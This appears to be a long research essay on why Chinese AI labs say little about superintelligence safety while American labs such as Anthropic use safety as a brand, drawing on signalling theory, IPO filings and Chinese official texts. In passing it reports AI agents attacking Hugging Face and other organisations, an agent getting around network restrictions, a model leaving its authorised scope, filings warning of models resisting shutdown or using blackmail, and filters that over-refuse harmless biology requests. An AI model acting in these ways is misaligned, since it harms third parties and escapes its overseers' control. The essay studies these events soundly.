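| Business expansion, investments and possible acquisitions | 15% | 5.9 billion |
| Capital structure and working capital | 25% | 9.8 billion |

In July, Tang's four priorities included "fully self-training" and safety governance. In September, Zhipu named fully self-training as one use for the largest share of the money, 60%, but listed no separate funding for safety governance. It may pay for safety out of the 60%. Elsewhere, Zhipu has listed alignment fine-tuning among the research it would fund from a share placing, though that term usually means ordinary training to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

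Zhipu's results briefing on 31 August followed the same pattern, judging by the report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The company had spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in six months and lost 2.07 billion. Analysts asked why it kept refining one base model instead of training a bigger one. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, described a path from chatbots through coding and agents to "Autonomous AI", but in that report he said nothing about controlling it.

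Tang told the same briefing that Zhipu and several security teams had found 2,436 software vulnerabilities in real code, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. He used the figure to show investors that skills learned from programming carry over to other work. An American lab might have put it in a safety report as a sign of what its model could do if misused.

Investors pay for ambition. Zhipu sold shares at HK$116.20 in January and HK$1,588 in July, though it priced a new placing at HK$714 in September. This gives Zhipu a strong reason to talk about AGI, but the accounts of its announcements contain no statement about superintelligence safety.

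### The argument from selective silence

Wu, Tang and Yao Shunyu all made large claims about what AI will do. Even DeepSeek, the quietest of the labs, wants to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor. If companies announce a technology's power but not its dangers, reluctance to make grand claims cannot by itself explain the omission.

Wu's speech is the clearest example. The low-profile norm discourages attracting attention, but he had already attracted as much as a Chinese executive could expect by telling a conference that AI would surpass humanity. Two more sentences about keeping AI under control would hardly have made him more conspicuous, and might have made him sound more modest.

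The argument is weaker for Zhipu, because Tang mentioned safety in July and human review in September. It also does not apply to companies that stay quiet about everything. A norm of keeping a low profile could still make executives speak less often, giving safety fewer chances to come up, while something else determines what they say when they do speak. In that case the norm would explain part of the silence at a company like DeepSeek but almost none of it at Alibaba.

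### Taking AGI seriously but not superintelligence

A simpler explanation is Thibodeau's impression that the Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". People who expect AI to match human abilities but not far exceed them would talk a lot about progress but very little about losing control.

The phrase does not literally fit Wu, who put superintelligence in the title of his speech, but it fits the speech's content better. The superintelligence he describes produces "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" who work for people, and it multiplies the output of a day's work by ten or a hundred. This is a much better version of the AI that Alibaba already sells. He leaves out what makes superintelligence frightening, which is that such a system might have aims of its own and be better than people at pursuing them.

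Other observers disagree about how much these companies believe their own claims. In September 2025 afraw found a "faith gap" in China even about AGI, which people talked about constantly but didn't believe in. A year later Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies were more serious about AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people thought, though he called himself an outlier. Zhipu's spending supports Chorzempa's view, since a company is unlikely to put HK$23.5 billion towards an idea it doesn't take seriously. But a company could also want a self-training model just to make the next model cheaper to build, without expecting it to lead to superintelligence.

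Chorzempa adds that the Chinese labs see themselves as followers who can rely on American work on alignment (making an AI's aims match those of its developers). Such a lab could take superintelligence seriously and still have no safety plan of its own to announce.

Yao Shunyu suggests a different cultural cause. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that people in China "prefer to work on safer problems", meaning problems already shown to be solvable. Chinese teams can quickly reproduce a method once it works elsewhere, but few want to spend years on a question that may have no answer. He was talking about long-term memory and continual learning, but his point applies even more to controlling a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. If he is right, culture does contribute to the silence, through researchers' choice of problems rather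 than a dislike of attention.

### A stricter norm for talk of danger

The best defence of the cultural explanation is that the norm of keeping a low profile may restrict claims about danger more tightly than claims about progress. This is plausible because a founder who promises AGI is helping with a national project, and officials are happy to repeat the claim. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* calls Zhipu the first listed company in the world centred on AGI foundation models. Warning that AGI could escape human control, however, suggests that the project may be a mistake. It also implies that the founder's own company is powerful enough to endanger everyone, which some listeners would take as an even bigger boast than promising AGI.

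Better evidence could show whether such a norm exists:

- Other founders, investors or the press would treat an executive who warned about superintelligence worse than one who promised it.
- Early drafts of speeches like Wu's would contain passages about danger that colleagues had removed before delivery.
- Executives would discuss loss of control more freely in private, or when working abroad, than on a stage in China.

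The little evidence available, however, suggests that people are not punished for speaking about AI's risks. Chen Deli of DeepSeek warned about AI's effect on society at a government-backed conference, his colleague Liu Shengyu published his worries on a blog, and neither seems to have suffered for it. But both were employees and neither was talking about loss of control, so there may still be a stricter norm for founders or for that subject. Liang did not raise the danger in his closed meeting either. A good test would be to compare what Yao Shunyu wrote about safety at OpenAI with what he wrote at Tencent.

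This stricter norm, if it exists, differs from the one the cultural explanation started with. A rule that lets an executive announce superintelligence to a large audience, as long as he leaves out the risks, has little to do with modesty or a preference for demonstrating engineering over talking about it. It is closer to a taboo on one subject, and if executives observe it because they fear officials, it is self-censorship.

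## Safety as a public brand in American labs

American executives face no obvious taboo on talking about AI's dangers. Anthropic in particular uses such talk for safety branding, presenting itself to recruits, customers and officials as unusually careful about AI risk. The care behind such branding may be real. But if a reputation for caution benefits companies in the United States, American labs have a reason to speak publicly that Chinese labs may lack, and modesty explains less of the difference between the two countries.

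### What a lab gains from each audience

Recruits are the first audience for a lab's safety brand, because labs compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom worry about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "become much more interested" in it. He calls this process a "race to the top" and thinks that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

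Anthropic told investors much the same in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO). According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the founders present their devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage that helps attract talented staff. They also warn that drifting from the mission could damage the culture behind Anthropic's success.

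To customers, safety mostly means reliability. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Five large business customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But a bank that wants a predictable chatbot may not care about superintelligence, and safety measures put other customers off. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

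Officials can reward or punish a company for a careful reputation. They can reward it by listening to the company when they write rules, and Anthropic helped shape SB 53, California's AI safety law. In early 2026, Anthropic clashed with the US military over the use of its models, including for surveillance. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that supporters wrote encouraging messages in chalk outside the company's headquarters. But the administration threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have severely damaged its business. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, treated Anthropic's principles as a reason not to buy its models, saying he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model "wedded to" its maker's policy preferences.

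### From the founding of Anthropic to the call for a slower pace

Anthropic's brand begins with its founding story. Its seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI, and they say they started their own company in 2021 because they wanted one that put safety first from the beginning. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported that in 2023 they were also handing control of the board to outside experts with only a limited financial stake in the company's success.

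That arrangement looks weaker in the 2026 prospectus. The experts' trust still elects directors, but the founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows AI safety closely and is often critical of the labs, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

In July 2023, OpenAI published a post called *Introducing Superalignment*, announcing a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team, which would get a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI also used the post to recruit, urging machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it.

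Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards). It sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards.

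Amodei did not support a general slowdown in 2023 because, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. By September 2026, early signs of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

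Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to admit independent evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later called a slowdown in research unlikely and suggested withholding new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them is a much smaller concession than slowing research, since a lab can lose control of a model it has never released.

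In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then, evaluators had started working inside Anthropic.

### Whether the brand helps with hiring

The most often quoted figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks where engineers work. It invests in start-ups, so it is not a neutral source on whether they are good places to work.

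| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

The retention figures are from SignalFire (2025) and cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop reports the hiring ratios, which SignalFire published later in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1.

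These numbers are consistent with the idea that people want to work for a careful lab, but they are weak evidence for it. Anthropic was small in early 2023, so 80% of its recruits up to then is only a small number of people. They also joined before the company had a scaling policy, so the policy cannot have attracted them, though it may have persuaded some to stay. Anthropic's value was also rising fast, which gave anyone with shares a good reason not to leave.

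DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did, with high pay and strict clauses against joining competitors. SignalFire expected some of the lopsided movement between labs for ordinary reasons, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team from which people could leave. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), which looks at engineering employers more broadly, lists Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retention, and none of them recruits engineers mainly by warning about AI.

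More recent job moves are hard to interpret either way. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in July 2026, while Noam Shazeer, another prominent Google researcher, went to OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left the start-up she had co-founded and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. She cited her health and wanting a more focused job.

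Surveys show that many researchers care about safety, but not that they choose employers for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 70% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. The survey did not test whether they would take a lower salary or turn down a job over safety.

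Departures are better evidence that concern about safety affects at least a few careers. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, publicly criticised its priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month. But Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI that spread widely. A lab that recruits people worried about AI may later lose some of them because they judge it too reckless.

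Amodei's account is the most direct evidence about motives, but it is weakened by the fact that candidates know what Anthropic wants to hear. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that candidates will cite a safety practice to show that they fit the culture, and that rival companies will then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

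The causal evidence is therefore weak. Stronger evidence would compare how many candidates accepted Anthropic's offers before and after a change in its safety promises. The company made such a change in February 2026, when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Seven months later it had about 5,300 employees. This suggests that the pledge was not essential to its appeal, although a booming company might have grown as fast despite losing some cautious recruits.

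### When speaking tells the public something

Outsiders want to know whether they can tell a careful lab from a careless one by what each says about safety. Two classic economics papers give different answers for different kinds of talk.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. Suppose a degree is harder for less able people to obtain. If employers pay graduates a large enough premium, only able people will find a degree worth the effort. The degree then reveals ability even if the course taught nothing. It is a costly signal, as is DeepSeek's release of its model weights.

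*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who has to act on it. The speaker's messages carry no direct penalty or reward, and are now known as cheap talk. They can still be informative if the two want similar things, but they become vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. In the paper's best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the speaker always wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is a quarter or more, the messages convey no information. A lab that wants to look careful whether or not it is careful is in a similar position to the speaker.

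An invented example shows how this applies to safety statements. Suppose that speaking about superintelligence brings any lab a benefit B in recruits, sales and influence, but also leads people to ask questions. The burden of these questions is 4 for a careful lab, which only has to answer them, and 12 for a careless lab, because they will expose it or force it to do work it has avoided. A lab speaks if B exceeds its burden.

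| Case | Careful lab's gain from speaking | Careless lab's gain from speaking | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B = 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Only the careful lab |
| 2. B = 10, and the careless lab's cost falls to 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Both |
| 3. B = 3, with the original costs and a political penalty of 5 | 3 − 4 − 5 = −6 | 3 − 12 − 5 = −14 | Neither |

In case 1, an observer can conclude that a silent lab is careless. In case 2, the observer can't tell from what labs say which one is careful. The careless lab even gains more from speaking, because it doesn't intend to keep its promise. In case 3, the observer can't learn anything from a lab's silence.

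In case 3, even the careful lab would stay quiet without the political penalty, because with a benefit of only 3, speaking would leave it with a loss of 1. If the benefit were 10, the lab would speak despite a penalty of 5, because it would still gain 1. Weak rewards can therefore produce silence that looks like the result of fear.

The example holds B fixed, but in practice the benefit depends on whether the audience believes what it hears. If every lab talks about safety, recruits and officials will probably stop rewarding talk and look for evidence that is harder to fake.

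### Promises withdrawn

The two American promises of 2023 can distinguish careful labs from careless ones only if breaking them would badly hurt a lab. They looked like credible signals because a fifth of a lab's computing power is worth a great deal of money, and a careless lab should be especially unwilling to promise a pause.

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI gained publicity and recruits from the team while committing far fewer resources than it had announced. The departures did some harm to OpenAI, because they made news and a rival hired Leike.

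Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted longer. In February 2026 the company replaced its scaling policy with a version that, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reproduces the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has defended the change as necessary flexibility. The argument that a lone pause might hand the lead to someone less careful is also reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge.

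A pledge to pause requires a lab to give up nothing until it would have to stop. If the lab can rewrite the policy before then, a careless lab can make the same pledge while giving up almost nothing, and the situation moves from case 1 towards case 2. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was ever about to trigger its own pause, so the episode doesn't prove bad faith, but it does reduce what outsiders can learn from the next such promise.

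### Costs that the labs did bear

Amodei made the best case for Anthropic's sincerity in October 2026, in reply to Calvin. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, he listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The clearest example is Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, when it had better safeguards. Until then, it gave them only to partners working on cyber defence. Amodei thinks this delay used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

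A delay like that costs careful and careless labs about the same revenue, but only the careful lab values preventing attacks, so willingness to delay distinguishes it from the careless one. The filters that annoy biologists are a good signal for the same reason, since a lab interested only in sales would have loosened them.

Other items on the list are less persuasive. Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China has strained its relations with business partners, but the limits also hold back its Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

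Besides the withdrawn pledge, Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled other items better, such as a letter to Congress in which it blamed a misconfigured test for its models' attacks on outside organisations.

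OpenAI also slowed its own work in response to safety problems in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training again after another of its agents got around network restrictions. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

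These pauses would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's character if it had made them before anything went wrong. Its agents had already hacked another company and politicians were asking questions, so even a careless lab might have stopped for fear of lawsuits. The shelved model is better evidence because OpenAI gave up revenue over what it found in its own tests, before the model had harmed any customer.

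Independent evaluators could make safety claims riskier for a careless lab. An outsider with an employee's access can see whether the lab does what it claims, so a careless lab that invites one in risks exposure. The effect depends on how independent the evaluator is. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm with a contract of that size has a reason not to offend its client.

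On this evidence, American statements about superintelligence mostly fit case 2. Any executive can make them, and some have done so with little to back them up. Some actions, especially holding back a finished model, fit case 1 better. If so, the lack of warnings from Chinese founders is a poor guide to how careful they are. Outsiders would learn more from whether their labs delay a model or publish an embarrassing test result.

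### Marketing, regulatory capture or real belief

One sceptical explanation for the warnings is that they make the product seem powerful, and a product that might end the world sounds valuable. Gizmodo took this view in passing in *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*, its report on the speech by DeepSeek's Chen Deli. It said that when an American AI billionaire says such things "it's probably just hype", but that Chen's worry seemed slightly more substantive, coming from a country whose government actually controls technology firms. Gizmodo also thought Chen sounded like he was repeating the party line, so speakers from either country would struggle to be believed.

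The timing of Amodei's essay made this charge more plausible. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead loses less from a slower race than one that has to catch up.

A second charge is regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later The American Conservative argued in more detail that expensive safety rules favour rich, established companies over start-ups that cannot afford to comply, so "pacing" would create a cartel. The magazine added that METR, an evaluator that Amodei favours, received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder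 now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, complicates the charge. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that it would override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put business interests ahead of safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated existing ideas for a few congressional offices and left out others that Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino also said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

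If Anthropic had wanted to burden smaller rivals with regulation, it would probably have drafted a stricter bill. But a light federal law that replaced stricter state laws would still benefit Anthropic, so the draft is evidence that it wanted lighter rules for itself.

The simplest reply to the sceptics is that the people at Anthropic believe what they say. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience with corporate spin to reject Sacks's charge, and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Their records support his judgment. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In the same article, the safety commentator Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried, but argues that the company benefits from presenting safety as a solvable problem, because this makes it acceptable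 for anyone to build AI.

The prospectus is some further evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Mowshowitz got the impression that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and makes the company sound as normal as possible. If the warnings were mainly meant to excite investors, it would be strange to soften them in a document written for investors. The prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

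Other readers found Anthropic's IPO filing alarming. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes a more ordinary fear, that failing to manage safety risks would hurt the company's brand and business. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, but the filing still shows that a lab can mention loss of control while asking for money. It is the nearest American counterpart to Liang Wenfeng's meeting with DeepSeek's investors.

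### How xAI and Meta differ

The American labs differ widely. Anthropic warns constantly and has the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, while xAI also issues warnings but has some of the lowest. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that asked labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems, and founded xAI the same year. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that his three words of support for Amodei in 2026 endorsed no particular policy. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now the owner of xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors in the filing for its 2026 share sale, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to them. The comparison is rough because SpaceX has other businesses to describe, but xAI is the best American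 example of case 2.

Meta has hardly used safety branding. Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. When Meta set up a superintelligence unit in 2025, it attracted researchers with enormous pay packages, which Amodei refused to match. A company that can outbid everyone has less need of a reputation for caution, so Meta probably gains less from speaking about safety than Anthropic does. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. But he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, which was a bigger sacrifice than Musk's endorsement.

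Meta is a problem for any explanation based on national culture. It operates in the same country as Anthropic, hires from the same pool of researchers and has no reputation for modesty, yet its leaders say little about losing control of superintelligence. Its different business and view of the technology are enough to explain their silence.

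## Other reasons for silence and how to tell them apart

Chinese labs could be quiet about superintelligence safety for reasons unrelated to keeping a low profile. Meta's leaders also say little about losing control of superintelligence, and nobody attributes their silence to a cultural norm of modesty. The cultural explanation holds only if the labs would speak without the norm. The four main alternative explanations are that founders fear taking a foreign side in a political dispute, that they have little to gain from speaking, that they report to officials and see no need to address the public, and that they think the danger is far off or is the American labs' problem. Under any of these, the subject would be equally absent from a company's website, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere.

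### The risk of siding with a foreign rival

In September 2026 the Chinese government made it awkward for a Chinese founder to agree with Anthropic. Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, likening it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times had already called it a "Cold War playbook".

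Amodei wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and asked Washington to keep limiting chip exports, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Qian quotes a passage in which he wanted to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible". A Chinese founder who endorsed the essay would have endorsed restrictions on his own supply of chips, so he could have refused for commercial reasons alone, without any fear of officials.

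Fear probably still plays some part. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese developers worry less about what a future model might do than about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business. She also describes a September 2026 essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information. A founder who reads the essay learns that AI risk is a matter for the security services, and so has good reason not to discuss it publicly.

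Yet only days before the rebuke, Chinese media had treated American warnings differently. On 10 September, Global Times reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The same day, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) gave a sympathetic account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The article said that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI, and that people might be losing control of it.

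On 12 September, an American executive turned the warning into a proposal to coordinate a slowdown and keep China behind. The political risk therefore seems to come mainly from backing that proposal. Saying that AI could escape control carries much less risk, since Global Times itself argued in its rebuke that shutting China out would raise the risk of loss of control.

If political risk explains the silence, labs should avoid what officials have condemned and speak more freely about what officials have approved. If the low-profile norm explains it, approval should make little difference, because a founder who repeats Xi Jinping's warning in a big speech attracts about as much attention as one who repeats Amodei's. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) offers a precedent for a shift in official attitudes. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers now sincerely believe in fighting climate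 change, after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety likewise has to look like a domestic priority and not a foreign demand.

### What Chinese editors cut and what they kept

Chinese translations of Western essays show what people in the industry cut when they are being careful. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports on 61 Chinese media sources that discussed one of four essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years:

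- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues for an American government project to stay ahead.
- "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, on how states might deter one another from building it.
- "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a scenario of a race between the United States and China.
- "The Adolescence of Technology" by Amodei, on the main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them.

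All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China. About 85% of the sources took no position on what they reported, and the tone was mostly serious and sympathetic. Coverage of the last two essays probably reached more than a million readers.

But only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four texts. It came up in 60% of the sources on "AI 2027" and 18% of those on Amodei's essay, which describes the Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

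According to AI Frontiers, the editors probably censored themselves. An order from the state is less likely because anyone could read the originals and some of the sources discussed China openly. Some editors may also have cut the geopolitics because their readers preferred technology.

The cuts show that people in Chinese technology will remove a sensitive passage without being told to, which the political explanation depends on. However, they removed references to the Party while keeping the warning about danger to humanity. If loss of control were the forbidden subject, they should have cut the warning instead. A defender of the political explanation can fairly reply that a journalist who relays an American's warning risks less than a founder who issues one about his own product. But the founder's risk is then partly commercial, since he could also lose customers and investors.

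### The state's own warnings

The political explanation is hardest to reconcile with the Chinese state's own warnings about loss of control, which have grown stronger over more than two years.

| Date | Official text | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, first edition | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
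| September 2025 | The framework's second edition | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; developers and users should aim at "preventing loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | The framework's 2026 edition | AI is increasingly able to act for people, affect the physical world and deceive |
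| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | In an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival |

The framework's language is clear. According to The Straits Times (2026), an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against risks to human survival. The regulator is also linked to a report on frontier risks published in September 2026. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America writes that the report covers a catastrophic loss of control of superintelligence and could pass for an American or European memo.

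Academics also speak freely about the subject. Zeng Yi, head of a Beijing safety institute, told the city's World Peace Forum in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). In January, People's Daily had published a dialogue with him about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report, lists a contributor from a state electronics standards institute. The subject's appearance in these places suggests that it is not dangerous in itself to discuss.

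A founder who studied the official texts closely might still be cautious. In July, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, signed Zhong Yan, that began by saying something humanity had long feared had finally happened. It cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control, and urged the world's leading AI companies to be prudent. But Zhong also presented the attack as proof that the American approach neglects safety. That framing makes it easy for Chinese executives to discuss an American model's escape, but it doesn't make it easier for them to admit that their own models might escape.

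Party publications differ on AI risk. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a journal that *Qiushi* also publishes online, that AI is a tool and not "digital life". He dismissed panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the language in the November *Qiushi* article the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but that others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

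None of these texts contains a call to slow down. After his remark on human control, Xi complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, apparently referring to American chip controls. In December 2026, after the *Qiushi* article, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he also said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao was able to reject Amodei's proposal and discuss runaway AI in the same appearance, and the head of a lab could do the same.

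Political risk therefore plausibly explains why no Chinese founder joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why founders do not repeat Xi's own words and say how those words would apply to their models.

### Whether the labs have spoken more since

A few labs have said a little more. DeepSeek published its risk policy 17 days after the *Qiushi* article. A policy with conditions for releasing model weights probably takes longer than that to write, so the article is unlikely to have prompted it, though it may have made publication feel safer. The 2026 framework is a more plausible influence. Still, official language alone does not seem to have been enough, because DeepSeek's policy came 27 months after the framework's first edition.

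Tang Jie promised "extreme safety governance" at Zhipu in July, the same month as Xi's speech. Mint reports that the plan included billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. That would be an enormous commitment for a company of Zhipu's size, but Zhipu earmarked nothing for it in its September fundraising.

The other disclosures concern agents that already exist. In May 2026 the regulator and two other agencies issued guidelines that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. DeepSeek now recommends limiting what agents may do and having people approve significant operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Alibaba lists human oversight among its principles for Qwen. These statements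 resemble the guidelines, perhaps because the companies adopted the state's vocabulary, or perhaps only because engineers everywhere recommend the same precautions.

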